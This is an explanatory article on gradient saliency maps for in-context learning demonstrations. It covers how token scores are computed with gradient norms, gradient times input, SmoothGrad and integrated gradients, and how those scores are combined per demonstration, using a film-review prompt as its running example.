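# Gradient saliency maps for in-context examples

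## What does it mean to ask whether a model attends to a demonstration?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its label or answer. The query, the new case that the model must answer, follows the demonstrations. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the method widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations before each query. They left open whether a model in this setting learns a task from scratch or recognises one from its training, and researchers have debated this in much of the later work on demonstrations. One tool used in this debate is the gradient saliency map, which scores each piece of the prompt by how strongly the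 model's answer responds to it.

A small prompt for sorting film reviews shows the format. It has four demonstrations, two for each label, and then a query:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot is dull and the ending is a mess.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A gripping story, beautifully filmed.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours of tedious, lifeless dialogue.
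Sentiment: negative

Review: The cast is superb and the jokes land.
Sentiment:
```

A capable model continues with "positive", but it is much less clear whether the four reviews above the query influenced that answer. "Superb" is praise in almost any text, so the model could have answered from that word alone.

### From prompt to answer

Before the model does anything, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows in a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding something to it. At the last position a final matrix then converts the vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are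 the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the film prompt, the logits of "positive" and "negative" matter most. Their difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so if the logit of "positive" is higher by 2, "positive" is about seven times as probable as "negative".

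One can also ask how fast an output would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. The answer is the gradient, a vector with one partial derivative for each entry of the embedding. Write $f$ for the output of interest, which may be a logit, a probability or the gap between two logits, and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. For a small shift $\delta$,

$$f(x_i + \delta) \approx f(x_i) + \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot \delta$$

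A saliency score condenses that gradient into a single number for the token, and there are several formulas for doing so.

Information passes from one position to another only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every position up to the current one an attention weight between zero and one, with the weights adding up to one. The head multiplies a vector from each position by its weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the vector at the current position. There is therefore no single figure for how much attention a token gets. Qwen3-4B, one of the models analyzed in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), has 36 layers with 32 heads in each, so 1,152 separate weights link any one demonstration token to the position where the answer appears.

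### Weight, sensitivity and dependence

Saying that a model attends to the first film review might mean that attention heads give the review's tokens high weights. It might also mean that the output is sensitive to those tokens, so a small change in their embeddings would change the output. Or it might mean that the answer would have been different without the review. People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false.

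Attention weights are the easiest measure to read off, but probably the poorest guide to a token's effect, which also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate a token's contribution to an attention layer by multiplying its weight, the relative length of its vector, and how closely that vector's direction matches that of the layer's output. In heads they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of the text received a lot of attention but contributed very little. They then blanked out tokens in order of supposed importance in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the damage to the models' predictions. Raw attention weight was the worst of the four rankings they compared at identifying important tokens, even though they had exempted the first token and others like it from removal, which if anything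 favored the attention ranking.

This suspicion predates these models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared all three quantities in the recurrent networks then used to classify text. They ranked the words of each input by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, τ was about 0.4 between attention and gradient and about 0.33 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On a set of newsgroup posts, both values were at most 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. In one negative review, the network put heavy weight on "waste", which seems a sensible basis for the classification, but Jain and Wallace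 could shift the weight to "was" and get practically the same output.

Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded more mildly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" which inputs matter, with many exceptions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule attention out as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts. The correlations come from networks with a single attention mechanism and should not be applied to a transformer with a thousand heads, though the newer experiments give similar results.

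Sensitivity and dependence are more closely related, but a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a whole review is a much larger one. Suppose that only the two labels are possible and that the logit gap between them is $g$. The probability of "positive" is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, and its slope with respect to the gap is $p(1-p)$. At a gap of 0 the slope is 0.25. At a gap of 7 the probability is 0.999 and the slope is below 0.001. If the four demonstrations had raised the gap from 0 to 7, deleting them would return the probability to 0.5, but the gradient of that probability with respect to their tokens could be minute because the curve is almost flat at the top. Ferrando and colleagues list this flattening, known as saturation, as a familiar weakness of plain gradients. A large gradient doesn't establish that the answer depends on a demonstration either, since a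 small shift in an embedding does not turn one word into another.

Dependence looks like the firmest of the three notions, and it is the one people care about for most practical purposes. Researchers test it by erasure: they remove or mask a token or a demonstration and check whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues write that a token has no influence if the probability of the answer does not change, but this inference can be wrong when demonstrations overlap. The first and third film reviews both show praise with the label "positive", and a model might need only one of them. Removing one would then change nothing, although removing both might change the output considerably. It also matters whether the question concerns one answer or many. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define a demonstration's utility as the rise in average error over a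 distribution of queries when it is removed. A demonstration with no utility on average may still have determined the answer to a particular query.

### Looking relevant and being used

A person could guess which demonstration helped most with the film query just by comparing the texts, without running the model. They would probably choose the first, because it and the query both praise a cast, and it mentions a funny film while the query mentions jokes.

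*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes the same distinction for explanations in general. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its output. The two properties are independent, and the paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a saliency map of the film prompt with its highest scores on "wonderful cast" would look right to nearly everyone, but that is no evidence that the map is faithful.

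In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that it is generally unclear which demonstration had the most influence in a real task, which leaves no known answer to check an attribution against, and that a model may solve the task from prior knowledge without using any of them. So they built artificial tasks, each with one demonstration that determines which rule applies.

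A demonstration can also look relevant and carry the right label but still make a model less accurate. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 correctly labelled sentiment demonstrations, then reversed the sentiment of the sentences, often by adding a negation, and changed the labels to match. With all 32 edited, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the sentences with neutral facts, such as one about the sun rising in the east, reduced accuracy only mildly. The smaller model was evidently using the edited reviews, but in a way that made it less accurate. The accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models hardly changed, so findings about demonstrations may not hold for models of every size.

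### The puzzle of the labels

The saliency studies grew out of a disagreement over whether models use the labels in their demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took prompts with 16 demonstrations and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. In the film prompt, this would mean choosing each review's label by coin toss. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model both to predict the label from the input and to score the input given each label. Scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, much less than one would expect if demonstrations worked like training data. For most of the models, scores stayed well above those with no demonstrations.

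Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the models tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an input followed by a label. They argued that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt in the strict sense of learning which inputs go with which labels.

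There were some exceptions to the average. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Random labeling also makes fewer labels wrong than it might seem, because with two possible labels, about half of the demonstrations keep the correct one by chance.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the demonstration labels, so that praise was labelled "negative" and complaints "positive" and no label could be correct by chance. They left the correct answers to the queries unchanged, so accuracy drops below 50% if a model follows the flipped labels and holds steady if it ignores them. With 16 demonstrations per label and every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models barely changed. GPT-3 models fell no lower than the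 level of guessing, so Wei and colleagues classed all of them as small, including the one with 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions never went clearly below chance, which suggests that size alone did not determine whether a model followed the flipped labels.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was small by Wei and colleagues' standards, and random labels contradict a model's prior knowledge less consistently than flipped ones do. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how performance was measured. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test and tracked the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. On film reviews, only the 40-billion-parameter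 Falcon model lost much accuracy. But the average log-probability of the correct label fell for the other Falcon models they tested too. For the 7-billion-parameter model it fell by 0.20, which is like multiplying the probability by about 0.8. Kossen and colleagues also noted that Min and colleagues had stopped at 16 demonstrations, whereas the harm from random labels grows as more are added, and that some of Min and colleagues' tasks were so hard for the models that there was little performance to lose.

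All of this describes the models of 2022 and 2023, and neither headline finding holds for models in general. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that when every demonstration carries the same label, accuracy falls to 12% or less in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao traced how models match labels to the inputs before them and found that the same parts do this in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, none bigger than the smallest PaLM.

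These mixed findings led Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, to compare saliency maps before and after altering the labels or wording of four demonstrations, two positive film reviews and two negative ones. Accuracy measures only the effect of the prompt as a whole. If random labels leave a model's accuracy unchanged, the labels may have had no effect, with the answer depending only on the words of the query. They may have served only to show that the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative". Or the pairing of reviews and labels may have influenced the answer, but too weakly to outweigh a word like "superb" in the query. A saliency map divides the model's response among the tokens, so a researcher can see which tokens the response is sensitive to, such as the "positive" after the first review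 or "superb" in the query.

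## How is a saliency score computed for each token of a prompt?

To make a saliency map for the film prompt, a researcher runs the model on the prompt and picks one number from its output, such as the logit of "positive". Backpropagation then calculates the gradient of that number with respect to each token's embedding. A gradient often has several thousand entries, so the researcher reduces each one to a single score.

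The procedure comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a network's score for a class. They treated the score near that photograph as a linear function of the pixels whose coefficients are the gradient, so a small change to a pixel with a large derivative is enough to alter the score. Jiwei Li, Xinlei Chen and colleagues applied the method to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), using word embeddings in place of pixels.

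### Choosing the output

The candidates are the answer's logit, its probability, the logarithm of that probability, and the loss, which for language models is normally the negative of the log-probability. If $t$ is the answer token, then for any embedding $x_i$ in the prompt

$$\nabla_{x_i}\, p_t = p_t\, \nabla_{x_i} \log p_t, \qquad \nabla_{x_i} \log p_t = \nabla_{x_i} z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla_{x_i} z_v$$

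The loss has the same gradient as the log-probability with the sign reversed. The probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_t$, which is the same for every token in the prompt. So for a given prompt, probability, log-probability and loss all rank the tokens in the same order by gradient size. The logit may rank them differently, because its gradient lacks the sum over all possible next tokens that appears in the log-probability's gradient.

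Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. This is a weak reason when choosing between two labels, since a word that makes "negative" less likely has helped to decide the answer. The logit can also mislead, because an input that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the probabilities, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box*. Similarly, the repeated word "Sentiment" in the film prompt might raise the logits of "positive" and "negative" by the same amount. It would then score highly on a map of the "positive" logit without having favored either label.

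The choice of output quantity can considerably change how tokens are ranked. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ranked the prompt tokens of 120 questions with integrated gradients, a method described below, and varied the output quantity. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The log-probability and probability rankings differ even though the gradients of the two quantities differ only by the factor $p_t$, because integrated gradients adds up gradients from many altered versions of the prompt, and $p_t$ changes from one version to the next.

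The loss, like the probability, flattens out when the model is confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, a 2026 study of how training documents influence a model, shows that the gradient of the loss is smaller than the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, by a factor of $1-p_t$. The same factor appears when the gradient is taken with respect to the prompt. It is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, and 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. The factor doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a prompt, but it can make one prompt's scores a hundred times smaller than another's just because the model gave its answer a higher probability.

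### Contrastive saliency and the foil

When a language model predicts the next word, it determines several things at once, such as the part of speech, tense and meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that an ordinary saliency map mixes the evidence for all of these. They gave GPT-2 "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". An ordinary map typically gives the highest score to "from", the word just before the answer. "From" explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why that verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

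Their remedy is to explain why the model produced the target $t$ instead of a named alternative, the foil $f$. In terms of logits, the output quantity becomes the gap

$$d = z_t - z_f = \log \frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

Anything that raises both logits equally now cancels out, and so does the sum over the rest of the vocabulary. When the foil was "crying", "dog" stood out as favoring "barking". When the foil was "walking", "stop" stood out instead, presumably because people more often want to stop something unpleasant. The prompt and the answer were the same in both cases, so only the foil changed the map.

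For the film prompt, "negative" is the obvious foil. With a foil such as "the", the map would explain why the model gave a label at all, and the format of the demonstrations would probably dominate it. In a task with five labels, each of the four wrong labels gives a separate map. Ye and colleagues use artificial tasks in which one demonstration decides between two rules, and their foil is the answer under the rejected rule. They subtract probabilities instead of logits. If only two answers are possible, this leaves the order of the gradient sizes unchanged, but the scores shrink as the model becomes more confident.

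A label may also have several spellings in the vocabulary, for example with and without a capital letter or a leading space. One medical study, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), had models rate risk as HIGH or LOW and pooled the variants of each word, $V_H$ and $V_L$, before taking the ratio:

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{v \in V_H} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_L} p(v)}$$

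To test the contrastive maps, Yin and Neubig took pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct form, and checked how highly each map ranked it. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally agreed better with the grammar than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. This is evidence only that the maps are plausible, because the test assumes that the models rely on the words a grammarian would point to. In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with an ordinary map (gradient times input) and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain from the foil was statistically significant but small.

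### Reducing a gradient to one number

The forward pass stores each layer's intermediate results. Backpropagation then starts from the chosen output and applies the chain rule backward through each layer until it reaches the embeddings. A single backward pass yields the gradients for all the tokens and can also yield gradients for attention weights. Two occurrences of the same word get separate gradients, so the "positive" after the first review may score differently from the one after the third.

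Write $f$ for the chosen output, which may be a logit gap, and $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f$ for its gradient at token $i$. The simplest score is the gradient norm, the size of this vector. Ye and colleagues, like Yin and Neubig, use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries. Google's prompt-debugging tool, which Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe, uses the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector:

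$$\lVert g_i \rVert_1 = \sum_k |g_{i,k}|, \qquad \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{i,k}^2}$$

The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently. A token with gradient $(3, -4)$ has an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5, while one with gradient $(6, 0)$ scores 6 on both, so the first token ranks higher under L1 and lower under L2. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among a pixel's color channels, and *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) also considers adding the entries with their signs. Large entries can cancel in such a sum, so $(3, -4)$ scores only $-1$.

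The gradient norm measures sensitivity and is never negative, so it can't show whether a token pushed the model toward the answer or away from it. It can also miss a token that mattered. Li, Chen and colleagues fed the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a simple recurrent network, which correctly classified it as very negative. The gradients were large only in the second clause, which the network classed as positive on its own. The network must therefore have relied on "I hate the movie", even though the gradients there were small. Li, Chen and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be too rough a guide to highly nonlinear models.

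Gradient times input brings in the embedding itself:

$$S_{\text{GI}}(x_i) = g_i \cdot x_i$$

This score is the dot product of the gradient $g_i$ and the embedding $x_i$. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) derived it in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* while looking for the most telling sentences in film reviews. They wanted one derivative for each word rather than one for each entry of its embedding. A network can represent a word as a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and multiply this vector by a table of embeddings to look up $x_i$. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is exactly $g_i \cdot x_i$. They used the loss on the opposite of the network's prediction as the output, and ranked words by the absolute value of the derivative.

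Shrikumar and colleagues give another reading of the same product, as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the embedding were zero:

$$f(X) - f(X_{i \to 0}) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

Here $X$ is the sequence of embeddings, and $X_{i \to 0}$ is the same sequence with token $i$'s embedding set to zero. Erasure measures the left-hand side directly by running the model again. Yin and Neubig replace the embedding with zeros, while Ye and colleagues block all attention to the token, which leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged. Setting an embedding to zero is a large change, so the gradient estimate can be poor where the output is nonlinear. Unlike the norm, the estimate has a sign. With the logit gap as the output, a positive score means that the token pushed the model toward the answer, and a negative score means that it pushed the model toward the foil.

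Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that if the gradient is multiplied by the input and black has the value 0, a saliency map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network depends on the ball. Token embeddings are rarely zero, but a token whose embedding has a small norm tends to get a smaller score.

### Gradients from more than one point

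All of these scores use the gradient at one point, the actual prompt. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. They therefore added random noise to the image many times and averaged the gradients. For a token, SmoothGrad is

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i} f(X + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

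Each $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh draw of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a norm or a dot product then turns $\bar g_i$ into a score. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than about 50 samples brought little visible improvement. They judged this largely by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with, so there is no particular reason to expect the same settings to suit text. Researchers do apply the formula to language models. For example, *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering a model's behavior, includes it among the ways to find influential tokens.

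SmoothGrad stays close to the original input, so it is little help against saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. Their solution, integrated gradients, follows the output along a straight line from a neutral baseline $X'$ to the real input and collects the gradients on the way. For entry $k$ of token $i$,

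$$\text{IG}_{i,k} = (x_{i,k} - x'_{i,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\, d\alpha$$

and the token's score is the sum over its entries. In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

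For any reasonably smooth function, the scores of all the tokens add up to $f(X) - f(X')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a check on the arithmetic. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the researcher should use more steps. The check can fail for other reasons in newer architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, Nguyen found that the sum was far off when the choice of parts changed along the path. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the error substantially.

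Even when the total is correct, there may be more than one reasonable way to divide it among tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, they restore uniqueness with different sets of assumptions.

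The choice of output quantity matters again, especially if demonstrations overlap. Shrikumar and colleagues add two inputs and pass the sum through the S-shaped curve that turns a logit gap into a probability. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the first input gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability can hardly go higher, so each gets 0.25. If contributions to the logit gap are measured instead, an input of 100 gets 100 regardless of the other input. They obtained these numbers with their own method, DeepLIFT, but integrated gradients from zero gives the same ones. In a map of the probability, two demonstrations that provide the same information may therefore each look half as important as either would alone.

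### Three tokens by hand

A prompt of three tokens, each with an embedding of just one number, is enough to see how the scores diverge. Call the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let the logit gap between "positive" and "negative" be

$$d = 2a + bc, \qquad a = 0.1, \quad b = 1, \quad c = 1.5$$

so that $d = 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7$. Token $a$ acts on its own. Tokens $b$ and $c$ have an effect only in combination, as a word in a review and its label might.

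The derivative of $d$ is 2 with respect to $a$, $c = 1.5$ with respect to $b$, and $b = 1$ with respect to $c$. With only one entry per embedding, these are also the gradient norms. Multiplying each by its input gives $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ for $a$ and $1.5$ for both $b$ and $c$. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the derivative with respect to $a$ is 2 all along the path, so $a$ again gets 0.2. For $b$, the derivative at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path is $\alpha c$, and

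$$\text{IG}_b = b \int_0^1 \alpha c \, d\alpha = \frac{bc}{2} = 0.75$$

The calculation for $c$ is the same with the letters exchanged.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.7 |

Token $a$ ranks first by gradient norm and last by the other two scores. The gradient norm measures the effect of a small change. Raising $a$ by 0.01 raises $d$ by 0.02, which is more than the same increase in $b$ or $c$ would. But the current value of $a$ is so close to zero that it accounts for very little of the gap.

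Gradient times input estimates how much $d$ would fall if one token were set to zero. Here the estimate is exact, because $d$ is a straight-line function of each token when the others are held fixed. The scores add up to 3.2, nearly twice the gap, so they can't be read as shares of it. Setting either $b$ or $c$ to zero removes the same product, so its value of 1.5 is counted in both scores.

Integrated gradients produces shares that add up to 1.7. It splits the product equally between the two tokens, but this is a convention, because removing either token would remove the whole product. DeepLIFT's rule for products gives the same equal split when the comparison values are zero. SmoothGrad would leave the first row of the table unchanged, apart from sampling error, because these derivatives change linearly with the inputs and the noise averages out.

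### The baseline

An integrated-gradients score is always relative to the baseline. If the baseline is $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$ instead of zero everywhere, the gap at the baseline is already 1, so the scores add up to only the remaining 0.7. Token $b$ gets 0 because it has the same value at both ends of the path. Token $c$ moves by 0.5 with a derivative of 1 throughout, so it gets 0.5, and $a$ still gets 0.2. Token $b$ therefore drops from a tie for first place to last, even though the model and prompt are the same.

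Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information and gives an output near zero. They use a black picture for images. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, though they acknowledge that a sequence of zero vectors isn't a valid input to a text model. Ye and colleagues also use zeros. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group, lists several alternatives in its *Week 7* teaching notes: padding or mask tokens, the average embedding, and random text. It warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Because most points on a straight line between embeddings correspond to no word, it also describes a variant that instead follows a path closer to the embeddings of real words.

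If the prompt contains demonstrations, one might also keep the query at its real value and start only the demonstrations from the baseline. The scores would then divide up the difference the demonstrations make to the model's output for this query. If everything starts from zero, the query's own words also receive part of the total, and "superb" could receive a large share.

### Answers of several tokens

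"Positive" may be a single token, but an answer like "science fiction" has at least two. The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is a sum,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_t$. To score it, a researcher appends the finished answer to the prompt and runs the model once over the whole text, a technique known as teacher forcing. Each position depends only on earlier tokens, so this one run gives the probability of every answer token in its place. The answer need not be the one the model wrote, and the same method works for a correct answer or a foil.

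The researcher then chooses which answer tokens to explain. The tool that Tenney and colleagues describe computes the loss at each position, multiplies it by a mask that is 1 for chosen tokens and 0 for the rest, and backpropagates the result. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, uses the summed log-probability of each option in a multiple-choice question to compute gradient times input for every question token, so each option has its own set of scores. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave models eight worked examples, in some cases with written reasoning, and computed scores for all the preceding text using only the final answer token.

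A saliency map that explains only a late token of the answer can understate the effect of the demonstrations. If a demonstration led the model to write "science", the next token, "fiction", may depend mostly on "science", so a map for "fiction" would show little of the demonstration's effect. In Nguyen's tests, the tokens that the model had already written received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen calls it a fallacy to conclude from such a map that the prompt did not matter. Explaining the whole answer and scoring only the prompt tokens avoids this problem. For gradient norm and gradient times input, this means leaving the answer's tokens out of the map. For integrated gradients, the prompt's scores also change, because the answer's tokens now keep their real embeddings all along the path.

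### Cost and access

Gradient norm and gradient times input need one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. Tenney and colleagues chose them because users of an interactive tool will not wait long for a map. SmoothGrad with 50 samples needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought integrated gradients within 5% of the correct total, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Erasure needs no backward pass, but it takes an extra forward pass for each token.

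The extra computation does not reliably produce a better map. *GrAInS* reports the best results with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient norm often did better in Ye and colleagues' tests on demonstrations. Wu and colleagues noticed that the gradient-based methods they tried gave significantly different values for the same text, so a score means little unless its method is stated.

Every gradient-based score also requires access to the model's weights and internal values. Tenney and colleagues had to add code to the models to record the embeddings during the forward pass, and they supply versions for open models such as Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Outsiders can't backpropagate through a model that a company offers only through a text interface. They can still try erasure, which means deleting words from the prompt and comparing the answers, or the probabilities if the company discloses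 them. Because they needed gradients and had limited computing power, Wu and colleagues used open models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters, even though the reasoning prompts they studied are known to improve accuracy mainly in models with more than 100 billion.

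## How are token scores combined by demonstration and compared between prompts?

A saliency map of the film prompt gives every token a score, including colons and line breaks. Researchers usually want to know about larger parts of the prompt, such as whether the first review influenced the answer more than the third, or whether flipping the labels reduced their influence. The first question requires combining token scores within one prompt, and the second requires comparing scores between two prompts. Choosing a different rule for combining or comparing scores can reverse the result.

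### From tokens to demonstrations

Let $D$ be the set of tokens in a demonstration, $|D|$ their number and $S_i$ the score of token $i$. The three usual rules are

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i \in D} S_i, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} S_i, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{i \in D} S_i$$

Suppose one demonstration has ten tokens with a score of 0.02 each, and another has three tokens with scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.12.

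| Rule | Ten tokens of 0.02 | Tokens of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The longer demonstration ranks first by sum and second by the other two rules. Which ranking is more useful depends on the kind of score. The sum has a clear meaning for gradient times input, where it estimates how much the output would fall if all of the demonstration's embeddings were zero, and for integrated gradients, where it is the demonstration's share of a fixed total.

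Sums of gradient norms are harder to interpret. A token's L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the token's embedding moves. The sum of the norms is the fastest rate when every token in the demonstration can move by the same distance, and the maximum norm is the fastest rate when only one token can move. The sum therefore favors long reviews because they have more tokens to move. The mean removes this advantage but falls when uninfluential tokens are added. If the shorter demonstration had ten more tokens, each with a score of zero, its mean would fall from 0.047 to 0.011, below the longer one's 0.02, even though the token with a score of 0.12 would be as influential as before.

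Papers differ in how they combine token scores. Ye and colleagues sum them and found similar results with the maximum, but their demonstrations are short and follow a template, whereas film reviews can differ greatly in length. Tenney and colleagues also sum scores when their tool displays whole sentences. They acknowledge that this may draw attention to long sentences, though they did not find it a major problem in informal use. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score every prompt token against every answer token, then average the scores over all token pairs from a given prompt sentence and answer sentence.

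A researcher can also score the demonstration as one unit, as Ye and colleagues did by averaging its token embeddings and computing a score for the average. This can give a different result from adding up token scores because the effects of different tokens can cancel. If all of the embeddings shift by the same small vector, the gradient for this joint shift is $\sum_{i \in D} g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at token $i$. Two tokens with gradients $(3, -4)$ and $(-3, 4)$ each have an L2 norm of 5, so their norms add up to 10, but their joint gradient is zero.

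Erasing a whole demonstration also treats it as a unit, and it avoids counting an interaction twice. In the three-token example with $d = 2a + bc$, gradient times input gave $b$ and $c$ 1.5 each, or 3 in total, but setting both to zero reduces the gap by only 1.5.

With any of these rules, the researcher has to decide which tokens belong to the demonstration. The words "Review" and "Sentiment" recur in every demonstration and may score highly because they are part of the format. The label is often a single token, so it has little weight in a mean over a long review. If the question is about labels, it makes more sense to keep label scores separate from review scores.

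### Signed and absolute scores

Gradient times input and integrated gradients can give negative scores, so a sum over a demonstration may hide large effects that cancel. Suppose the output is the logit gap between "positive" and "negative", and the words of one review contribute 0.30 in total while its label contributes −0.28. The demonstration's signed sum is 0.02, so it ranks below another demonstration with two contributions of 0.05, whose signed sum is 0.10. Summing the absolute values of these contributions gives 0.58 for the first demonstration and 0.10 for the second.

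The signed sum better shows the net effect of the demonstration, while the absolute sum better shows whether the model responded to anything in it. The difference matters when labels are flipped, because the review and its label may then push the model in opposite directions. *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020) ranks words both by their signed gradient times input and by its magnitude.

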